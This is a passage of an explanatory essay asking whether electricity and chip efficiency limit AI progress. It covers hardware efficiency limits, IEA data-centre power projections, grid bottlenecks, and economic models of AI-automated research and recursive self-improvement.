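A computer drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that improvement stops before that point. One standard deviation is about a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

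If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take 16 years and arrive around 2038. At Nvidia's recent rate of 28% a year, it would arrive around 2044.

The estimate is optimistic because it accounts for the wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not for fetching data from main memory. By the same paper's figures for modern chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic done on it, unless the chip can reuse the number many times.

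Estimated limits for "current technology" have also been poor predictors of later efficiency. In 2005 the engineer Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the day could reach about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. The supercomputer Frontier, completed in 2022, reached about 52 billion in benchmark tests that year, though its rated speed implies about 80 billion. Frank's estimate applied to the chips that existed in 2005, which the industry has since stopped making.

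The table applies the 207-fold gain to the Erasi equation, with the threefold margin throughout. It uses the H100 for the rows based on Carlsmith's brain estimates and Frontier for Blue Brain's simulation, which needs more precise arithmetic.

| Machine | Hardware of 2022 | Conventional chips at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beats one brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 2 kilowatts | 10 watts |
| Beats one brain, at 10¹⁷ | 210 kilowatts | 1 kilowatt |
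| Beats one brain, in Blue Brain's detail | 15 terawatts | 72 gigawatts |
| Beats all humanity, at 10¹⁵ | 17 terawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Beats all humanity, in Blue Brain's detail | 1.2 × 10²³ watts | 5.8 × 10²⁰ watts |

As before, these figures use rated speeds, so real machines would need more power. In the third row, the machine must reproduce the brain in biological detail, as Stiefel and Coggan believe, yet it would need only about 6% of American generating capacity. Their main case, in the bottom row, is a superintelligence that has to simulate the neurons of 8 billion people. It would still need hundreds of millions of times too much power, and no plausible improvement in ordinary chips would close that gap. But if Carlsmith's lower figure is right, chips at their limit would match a brain's computation on less power than the brain uses.

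### Other ways to save energy

Lowering precision is the easiest method and the one furthest along. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 could in principle save a factor of 16. Leading chips already compute with 4-bit numbers. Dettmers (2026) notes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips implement his findings on low-precision arithmetic in hardware. He also writes that this research has reached diminishing returns. This is plausible because a 4-bit chip can halve its precision only twice more, and a model needs bits to store its knowledge. Training at 4 bits is harder than running a finished model, so training has yet to gain some of the saving.

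Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout. Their circuits stay idle until a spike arrives, and the memory sits next to the circuits that use it, which saves the energy needed to move data across the chip. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Scaled up to 100 billion neurons, it would draw about 226 kilowatts, compared with the 78 terawatts that Blue Brain's simulation would need to run that many in real time. But Hala Point's neurons are the simple kind that Stiefel and Coggan say will not suffice. AI companies have not moved their leading language models to such chips, so nobody knows how much energy the chips would save on the work that data centres do now.

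Light can carry data with less energy than copper wire over all but short distances. Sending one bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, and a large AI system sends enormous numbers of bits. Data centres have long used optical fibre between racks of computers, and the industry is now moving the optical parts closer to the processors. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in 2025 and claimed that they were 3.5 times as power-efficient as earlier ones. That saving applies only to the network, which accounts for part of the system's energy use. The processors still do arithmetic with ordinary transistors.

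Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could get below the Landauer limit. Erasing information must produce heat, but a computer that keeps enough information to run each step backwards can avoid it. The circuits charge and discharge their transistors slowly and recover most of the energy. Slower switching requires more hardware for the same overall speed, and Ho and his co-authors add that designers would have to rework the circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized. Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer has to correct errors, which means erasing bits. Engineers have built small test circuits but nothing that could run an AI model of useful size.

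### Hippke's argument from diminishing returns

If chips have a floor on their energy use, perhaps that floor is enough to prevent a singularity. Hippke makes this case in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, another LessWrong post, from two assumptions:

1. Reversible computing is impractical, so the Landauer limit holds and 10²² FLOPs will always cost about one euro in energy. Hippke gives this a 90% chance.
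2. Intelligence grows more slowly than computation, with a chance of about 80%. Halving the time a calculation takes costs more than twice the energy, because some steps can't run in parallel and because raising a chip's clock speed raises its power disproportionately. Copies of an agent don't speed up most tasks in proportion either, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month.

Hippke adds that algorithms will stop improving at some point. Suppose an AI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on one kilowatt. A few more points might take ten kilowatts, and the next few a hundred, so growth in intelligence would stall before it became a singularity.

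The price of one euro gives quite a good estimate of how efficient ordinary hardware will become, even though one commenter gave the underlying assumptions less than a 1% chance of holding as a fundamental limit. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it implies 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, almost exactly the limit that Ho and his co-authors later found for 16-bit arithmetic on conventional chips.

But one euro for 10²² FLOPs is extremely cheap. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one euro pays for 116 days of its computation. The electricity to match ten thousand brains continuously for a year would cost about €32,000. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the bill rises to €3.2 million, still far less than ten thousand engineers earn in a year.

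Several commenters made the same point in other ways. One noted that a computer as capable as a human brain could be 10,000 times less efficient and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. That is roughly right. Such a computer would draw 120 kilowatts, or $12 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the American federal minimum of $7.25 but less than the minimum in Britain or Germany. Another argued from people who already exist. An exceptionally intelligent 20-year-old's brain has used about 3 megawatt-hours in its whole life, so physics must allow a mind of that quality to be trained for that much energy. (The commenter priced this at $30. At ordinary industrial rates it would be about $300.)

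Hippke replied that the 20-year-old started with 700 megabytes of DNA, which took evolution millions of years and a great deal of energy to produce. The commenter answered that writing down 700 megabytes takes only about 6 trillionths of a joule near the Landauer limit. Both are right. The brain is proof that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show how to find the design, and the search could take a lot of energy.

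Diminishing returns are the stronger half of Hippke's argument. One commenter who disagreed with the conclusion accepted that language models improve less than proportionally as they grow, citing the published results for GPT-3. But a small gain in measured ability can make a large difference to what a system can do. Gorillas, the same commenter noted, have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet humans are far more than twice as useful. A system no cleverer than the cleverest person but a thousand times faster would still transform the world.

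Hippke has no evidence about where the curve flattens. Hippke wonders whether IQ could level off at 210, which would put human intelligence near the top, but it might also be far below. Another commenter said that growth that stopped after "only" ten doublings beyond human level would still count as a singularity. On that view, Hippke has ruled out infinite progress, which hardly anyone expects, but not an intelligence explosion.

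### Has hardware stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, whose high estimate of the brain's computation dates from 2015, made a more immediate argument a decade later in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He thinks the gains from better chips are nearly over now, long before the Landauer limit. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Useful computation requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheap, but moving data gets rapidly more expensive with distance, so memory now takes up most of a chip.
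2. Graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then they have improved through features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic.
3. Those features are now used up. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Steady gains in AI take exponentially growing amounts of computation. Better chips used to pay for that growth, but from now on the cost itself must grow exponentially.

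He concluded in December 2025 that one or perhaps two years of scaling were left. He thought a superintelligence would not help, because it couldn't improve the chips much either, and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) is close to the physical optimum.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on chip software at Together AI, published a reply a week later, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's rated arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the rest. He also points out that models lag behind hardware, because the models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips. The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026).

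Low utilisation doesn't prove Fu right, because processors often sit idle while waiting for data, which is the bottleneck Dettmers describes. Going from 20% to full use would also be a one-time gain of at most a factor of five. Dirk Bruere, in a comment on the essay (2025), objected that Dettmers had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which store a value and compute with it in the same place. Memristors would address the memory problem directly, but they have yet to compete with ordinary chips for large models.

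Data on actual chips only partly support Dettmers's second step. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had risen by about 20% a year, with further gains from matrix circuits and lower precision, much as he says. But it also found that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. If the figures that gu-log reports are right, operations per watt also rose by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin with no change in precision, after the point at which he thought meaningful improvement had ended.

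Dettmers could dismiss that figure because it counts arithmetic that memory may not be able to keep up with. A better test includes memory and the links between chips. Using such a measure, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Most of this growth came from installing more chips. But capacity for agents also rose by about 77% per unit of arithmetic, so memory and connections were improving faster than arithmetic rather than holding it back. Some of that gain may come from the rack-level improvements that Dettmers expects to run out by 2027.

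Leading models also continued to improve during 2026, though better methods may have contributed as much as more computing. His deadline is the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The evidence so far is against his claim that chips had stopped improving.

Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical labour, which he thinks robots will mostly do too expensively to be worthwhile. He is not sceptical about desk work, and wrote a month after the essay that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. Such systems would remain affordable even if chips stopped becoming more efficient, since an H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. But growth would become more expensive, because every doubling of computation would need twice as much electricity.

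## Can electricity supply keep up with AI?

A shortage of electricity could slow AI down without putting superintelligence out of reach. The practical worry is that companies want to switch on new computers faster than utilities can power them. This worry is much better supported than Stiefel and Coggan's claim, because many planned data centres (buildings that house computers in bulk) are already waiting for electricity.

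### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Consumption rose 17% in 2025 to 485 terawatt-hours, and rose 50% in AI-focused data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises a report from April 2026.

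The IEA's projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has barely changed. It was 945 terawatt-hours in April 2025, according to the agency's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, and 950 a year later. The November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects about 1,000 and attributes three-quarters of the increase in demand to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

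A year has 8,760 hours, so one terawatt-hour a year is an average of 0.114 gigawatts. The table also includes the world's 8 billion human brains, which together draw 96 gigawatts at 12 watts each.

| | Terawatt-hours a year | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2024 | 415 | 47 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| All human brains | 841 | 96 |
| Data centres, 2030 (April 2026 projection) | 950 | 108 |
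| Data centres, 2030 (November 2026 projection) | 1,000 | 114 |
| All electricity, 2025 | 28,600 | 3,265 |

On these projections, data centres will overtake human brains in about 2029. That says nothing about how much thinking they will do, but it shows how little power thinking needs in principle. Machines as efficient as brains could match the whole species on about 3% of the world's electricity. (The world total comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026).)

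Worldwide, electricity supply is growing fast enough to keep up with AI. The IEA expects consumption to rise by roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours a year to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would account for about 9% of that growth, and industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning for much of the rest. But data centres cluster in a few places, and in the United States they could account for almost half of the growth in demand.

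### The largest sites

A single AI site can now use as much power as a city. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest operating site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, had 0.3 gigawatts of capacity running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that its American sites would pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 sites built specially for AI. Their combined capacity grew tenfold in the two years to September 2026, reaching 17 gigawatts, and will be about 50 gigawatts if the owners finish them all.

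The world's data centres can draw up to about 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects another 120 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Average use in 2025 was under half of capacity, partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will each draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts to train a single AI model. At the top of that range, a run would use as much power as 16 large nuclear reactors produce.

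### Why new data centres have to wait

The wait usually starts with the grid. Before a utility connects a large customer, it has to check that its lines and power stations can handle the extra load, and it may have to build more. Projects therefore queue for connections. By February 2026, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects had stalled in these queues worldwide, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), which summarised another IEA report. That is 20 times the capacity of all existing data centres, but the queues also include wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which would add supply or help to balance it.

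Britain has 140 proposed data centres that could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can supply at peak. The IEA does not expect developers to build everything they have proposed.

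New transmission lines are especially slow to build. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, about as long as some very large data centres, while transmission works can take three to five times longer. A company can therefore finish a data centre, and even pay for a power plant, years before a transmission line connects them. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the utility AEP paused all new data-centre connections in Ohio because its grid could not take the load.

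Equipment is scarce as well. A data centre needs transformers to reduce the grid's high voltage to a level its machines can use. Delivery took 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and now takes four or five years, according to New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI). The institute adds that China is the largest producer of this equipment. Gas turbines are also in short supply, after orders rose 70% in 2025.

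Data centres also need permits. The IEA reports that the number of applications is straining planning and regulatory systems, which must handle new factories, vehicle chargers and power plants at the same time. Local opposition makes approval harder, since residents object to the environmental effects and blame data centres for higher electricity bills.

The evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is weaker than the complaints suggest. The IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share can lower everyone's bills, because it helps cover the grid's fixed costs. If the utility has to build new lines and spreads the cost over all its customers, bills go up. The outcome depends largely on how regulators set the charges.

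### Ways round the grid

The most direct way to avoid the queue is to generate power on site. Many American developers plan to burn natural gas next to their data centres, and some are installing jet engines as generators. But on-site plants have to be larger than the load they serve, because they have no grid to draw on when a generator fails or demand jumps. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than demand.

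Developers who generate their own power also have to wait for turbines, so they may not save any time. When the IEA checked American on-site gas projects by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. The IEA thinks such plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. This would be between an eighth and just under a quarter of the new data-centre capacity it expects.

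Nuclear power will take longer. By the end of 2025 technology companies had signed agreements for 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, up from 25 a year earlier, according to the IEA (2026). None of these reactors is likely to run before about 2030.

Flexible connections could make a larger difference sooner. Utilities build a grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it has spare capacity most of the time. If a data centre agrees to draw less from the grid in those hours, by pausing some work or switching to batteries, the utility can connect it before building anything new. The IEA estimates that flexible connections, together with equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues.

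Webber points out in *Is AI Too Power-Hungry for Our Own Good?* that training can also happen anywhere, and expects companies to move abroad rather than wait for a grid connection in the United States. China is better placed for electricity. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst who toured China's AI centres in 2025, found that people there treated supply as a given. Epoch AI has also outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this.

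All these methods cost more than an ordinary grid connection, but AI companies can afford them. Webber, an energy engineer at the University of Texas, estimates that energy makes up less than 10% of the cost of AI systems, with most of the rest spent on chips and staff. If that is right, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by less than 10%.

A rough calculation from the IEA's figures supports him. The agency expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres and 120 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, which works out to about $33 billion per gigawatt, or $6.7 billion a year over five years. Running a gigawatt all year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.88 billion, so electricity would make up about 12% of the total, or 6% if the site ran at half load. Developers will pay for jet engines because leaving a data centre idle loses far more money than buying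 expensive electricity.

### Is power the binding constraint?

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is among those who see electricity as the binding constraint on AI, meaning that relieving any other shortage would not speed up progress. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, states this idea as a rule that AI capability scales with the power available. CSIS thinks this rule is replacing Moore's law. Goldman Sachs has warned that the weak American grid could severely restrict the industry's growth, according to Fortune.

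NYU DRI provides the strongest figure for the view that electricity supply can't keep up with AI. Companies planned 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity for 2026, and by spring nearly half of it faced delay or cancellation, which NYU DRI attributes to a shortage of power equipment. But even if half the capacity is delayed or cancelled, about 6 gigawatts would still open in the United States that year.

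Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI took the opposite view in December 2025, arguing in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* explains that these newsletters give their authors' opinions, which the organisation does not necessarily share. But other Epoch AI research found that builders of AI supercomputers will probably get the chips and money they need but may run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

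The record for individual sites so far supports the optimists. The largest AI data centre kept doubling in size every ten months up to September 2026, even as complaints about the grid grew. But this evidence is biased, because the richest companies build the largest sites and can outbid everyone else for turbines and transformers. Smaller developers may be much worse off.

The IEA says advanced chip packaging and memory chips are also in short supply, along with power equipment, and it expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Extra power doesn't help a developer who can't get memory. The agency says these bottlenecks make rapid growth less likely in the next few years, but that solving them could push electricity demand above its projections after 2030.

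The IEA's projection implies a sharp slowdown in the growth of AI computing. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If chips also become 40% more efficient every year, they will be 5.4 times as efficient by 2030, and the world could do about 16 times as much AI computing as in 2025. If computing instead grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, it would increase 119-fold over those five years.

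To keep up that rate, AI would need 22 times as much power by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, so this would mean about 660 gigawatts, more than half of all American generating capacity. Nobody projects anything close to that. Electricity therefore looks likely to slow AI's growth before 2030 unless chips improve much faster or companies want less computing, but a 16-fold increase in five years is still very fast.

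Amory Lovins (2025), an energy analyst, thinks the expected demand may never arrive. He recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry said information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Many people believed this forecast, which proved far too high. He fears that utilities will waste hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants for AI, whose efficiency he says quadruples roughly every year. Computing could disappoint investors again, but so far cheaper AI has led people to use much more of it. Data-centre consumption in 2025 also grew about as fast as the IEA had projected.

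### Hossenfelder's objection

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder used the practical argument against a rapid intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in 2024 that the most advanced models would run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of about a trillion dollars. He thought natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could supply even the 100-gigawatt cluster.

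Hossenfelder replied in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). She agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and begin to improve its own algorithms. But she thought that 100-gigawatt clusters would require changing the entire world economy, because a manufacturer can't make more of one advanced product unless its suppliers make more of every component. People also have to approve plans and move materials, which they do slowly. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next large collider. She expected the changes Aschenbrenner described, including an army of robots, to take decades at best.

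She looks right about the date. A 100-gigawatt cluster running at full power in 2030 would use nearly as much electricity as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use that year. At $33 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $3.3 trillion, over three times Aschenbrenner's estimate.

It is less clear that it will take decades. If the largest site keeps doubling every ten months from its size in September 2026, it will reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in the spring of 2032, only a year or two behind Aschenbrenner's schedule. The trend will probably slow before then, since the last step would put almost as much capacity on one site as the whole industry expects to add by 2030. Still, companies have gone from a few hundred megawatts to nearly a gigawatt without changing the entire economy, and 10 gigawatts by the early 2030s seems plausible. Her objection also depends on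 the assumption that an intelligence explosion needs clusters of that size.

### The ecological version

Other writers have argued that the limit is what the planet can supply. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, predicted that the Internet would consume all the world's electricity by about 2062. "Noosphere" is a term from the 1920s for the sphere of human thought, which he identified with the Internet. He assumed that the information stored there grows exponentially:

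y = y₀e^(kt)

Here y is the amount of data stored after t years, y₀ is the starting amount (1,000 exabytes, or 10²¹ bytes) and k is the growth rate. The Internet and other information technology then used about 2% of the world's electricity, which he equated with the output of 30 nuclear power stations. The world's entire supply would therefore equal the output of 1,500 stations. He expected the Internet to need 990 stations by 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity, and all 1,500 about 17 years later. He concluded that a singularity was impossible with current technology.

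The electricity figures don't follow from the equation, because they rise by a constant 30 power stations a year while the stored information is supposed to grow exponentially. If electricity use had doubled every two years, as the amount of data was assumed to, the Internet would have used the entire electricity supply by about 2024. Data centres used about 1.5% of the supply that year, because computers became more efficient as they stored more.

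Lahoz-Beltra offered a second model, borrowed from ecology, in which the Internet is a predator and electricity its prey. In such models, foxes multiply while rabbits are plentiful, then starve when they have eaten too many, and the rabbits recover. He called the model a metaphor, and he took it to suggest that a singularity might still be possible later, with efficient hardware that adapts to the energy available. Data centres that cut their use when the grid is short of power are a modest example of such adaptation.

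In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, a chapter of Springer's collection *The Technological Singularity*, Peacock (2017) argues more broadly that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He thinks societies should cultivate human ingenuity, which has solved such problems before, rather than count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue them.

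Data centres themselves are a small part of that problem. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or roughly 2% of emissions from electricity generation. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% that year. But Peacock's argument doesn't depend on those amounts, because a civilisation struggling with droughts and failed harvests might have little money left for even efficient data centres.

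## Could AI improve itself without more electricity?

Even when a shortage of electricity limits how many chips can run, people can still find ways to use those chips better. A method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic takes about half the electricity, without requiring a new power station or chip design.

One public contest shows how large such savings can be. In early 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released code that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. By January 2025, other programmers had reached the same accuracy in 3 minutes on the same hardware, according to a forum post quoted in metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*. At 700 watts per chip, that cut the electricity used from 4.2 kilowatt-hours to 0.28. The contest later reached 82 improvements and a 33-fold speed-up, according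 to The Decoder.

If AI systems did this kind of research themselves, each improvement would let the same chips run more copies of the system, or a cleverer version of it, and these would find further improvements. This software feedback loop is the purest case of Hutter's "inward" explosion. It is a serious problem for the energy argument because it works even if the power supply never grows.

### How fast do methods improve?

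Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, collect the published estimates.

| What researchers measured | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
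| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Training a model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| All stages of making a language model, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times |
| All stages of making a language model, 2026 estimate | 10 times |

Most of these rates are well above the 40% a year at which AI chips are becoming more energy efficient. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think conventional chips can still become 207 times as efficient, which might take 16 years at that rate. Better methods would save as much energy in under five years if they tripled efficiency each year.

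Companies have mostly used these savings to build better models rather than to cut their electricity bills. A more efficient training method lets them make the same model for less or a better model for the same amount, and Forethought notes that developers generally much prefer the better model.

The IEA's projection implies a 16-fold increase in AI computing from 2025 to 2030. Even if electricity limits growth to that amount, threefold yearly gains in methods would make each unit of computing 243 times as effective by 2030. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate while growth in computing slowed, which is the main point in dispute.

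### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. But better AI also supplies more researchers to do that work. Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate how these two effects oppose each other.

Imagine a program that can do everything an AI researcher does. It writes one paper a month, and the available chips can run one copy of it. After two papers, the program has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies.

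- If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress fades.
- If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Progress speeds up, and the model would reach infinity after 8 months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling rises by more or less than a factor of two.

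Forethought expresses this as the returns to software research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many copies of the AI can run on the same hardware to do that research, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware and that the first doubling takes 30 days.

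| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 13 times |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 47 times |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4,600 times |
| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | infinite on day 102 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | infinite on day 81 |

An r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which physical limits would end before the date in the table. But even an r of 0.7 gives a 47-fold gain in a year with no extra electricity. Forethought considers that roughly comparable to how fast the leading systems improve now with new chips and bigger budgets.

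How long the loop could run depends on how inefficient training is at the start. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs by age 25. A recent training run takes about 10²⁶, over a hundred times more, so efficiency could double about seven times before machines learn as efficiently as people. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, machines are already almost that efficient. Forethought sees no reason why human learning should be the limit, but people are the only known example of learning that efficiently.

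In a later simulation, Forethought also varied how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over the work. This matters because the computing power that trains a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if each copy has to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

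### What is r in practice?

Researchers can estimate r from human research by comparing how fast an algorithm improved with how fast the field grew. Forethought collected these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, per unit of training data | 1.6 |
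| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

The estimate for algorithms in general is the roughest. It compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of around 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Forethought first estimated r for AI software at 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements that these studies leave out, such as better use of trained models. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers got more computing power every year, which the loop would not. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes 29% less time.

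The reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If much of the progress that these studies attribute to people came from growth in computing power, the true r is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by counting computing power as a research input alongside staff. They estimate that computing power, staff and efficiency each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at 1, the dividing line. It comes out at exactly 1 only because the estimates are round numbers. The same calculation gives 2.1 if efficiency rose tenfold a year, as in one of the estimates above, and 0.4 if it rose by half, a rate the paper cites for small models.

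### The case that computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips and electricity. Final training runs take only a small share of research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. An automated researcher that couldn't run experiments might be of little use, even if it needed very little electricity to think.

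AI agents' own thinking takes little power. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at a time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each used 530 watt-hours in eight hours, the earlier estimate for a day's skilled work, together they drew about 2 megawatts. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the power at a gigawatt site. So if a shortage of electricity stops the software loop, it will most likely do so by limiting experiments.

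Economists would ask how easily researchers can replace computing power. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard formula for research effort R, giving equal weight to researchers L and experimental computing E, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Start with L and E both at 1. Then let AI multiply the researchers by a thousand while computing stays fixed:

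| σ | Research effort rises |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 (by its limiting formula, √(LE)) | 32-fold |
| 2 | 270-fold |

When σ is 0.5, a million-fold increase in researchers would not get past the factor of two either, because the experiments they need can't grow. The shortage barely slows the loop when σ is 2.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. In their basic model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes. When they accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with the leading models, the two became complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues fairly call the findings inconclusive, since the answer depends on which kind of experiment one thinks matters.

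Forethought has several replies to the bottleneck argument:

- Better methods make experiments cheaper too. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing.
- With plenty of automated researchers, a company could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, choose the most informative ones and stop each test as soon as the result was clear.
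- Some improvements need few large experiments, such as better instructions for a model or better tools around it.

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods helped large models more than small ones, which complicates the reply about small experiments. They estimated gains of about 2.5 times a year for models of leading size but only 1.5 times for small ones. Researchers who can test only at small scale might therefore miss an important idea.

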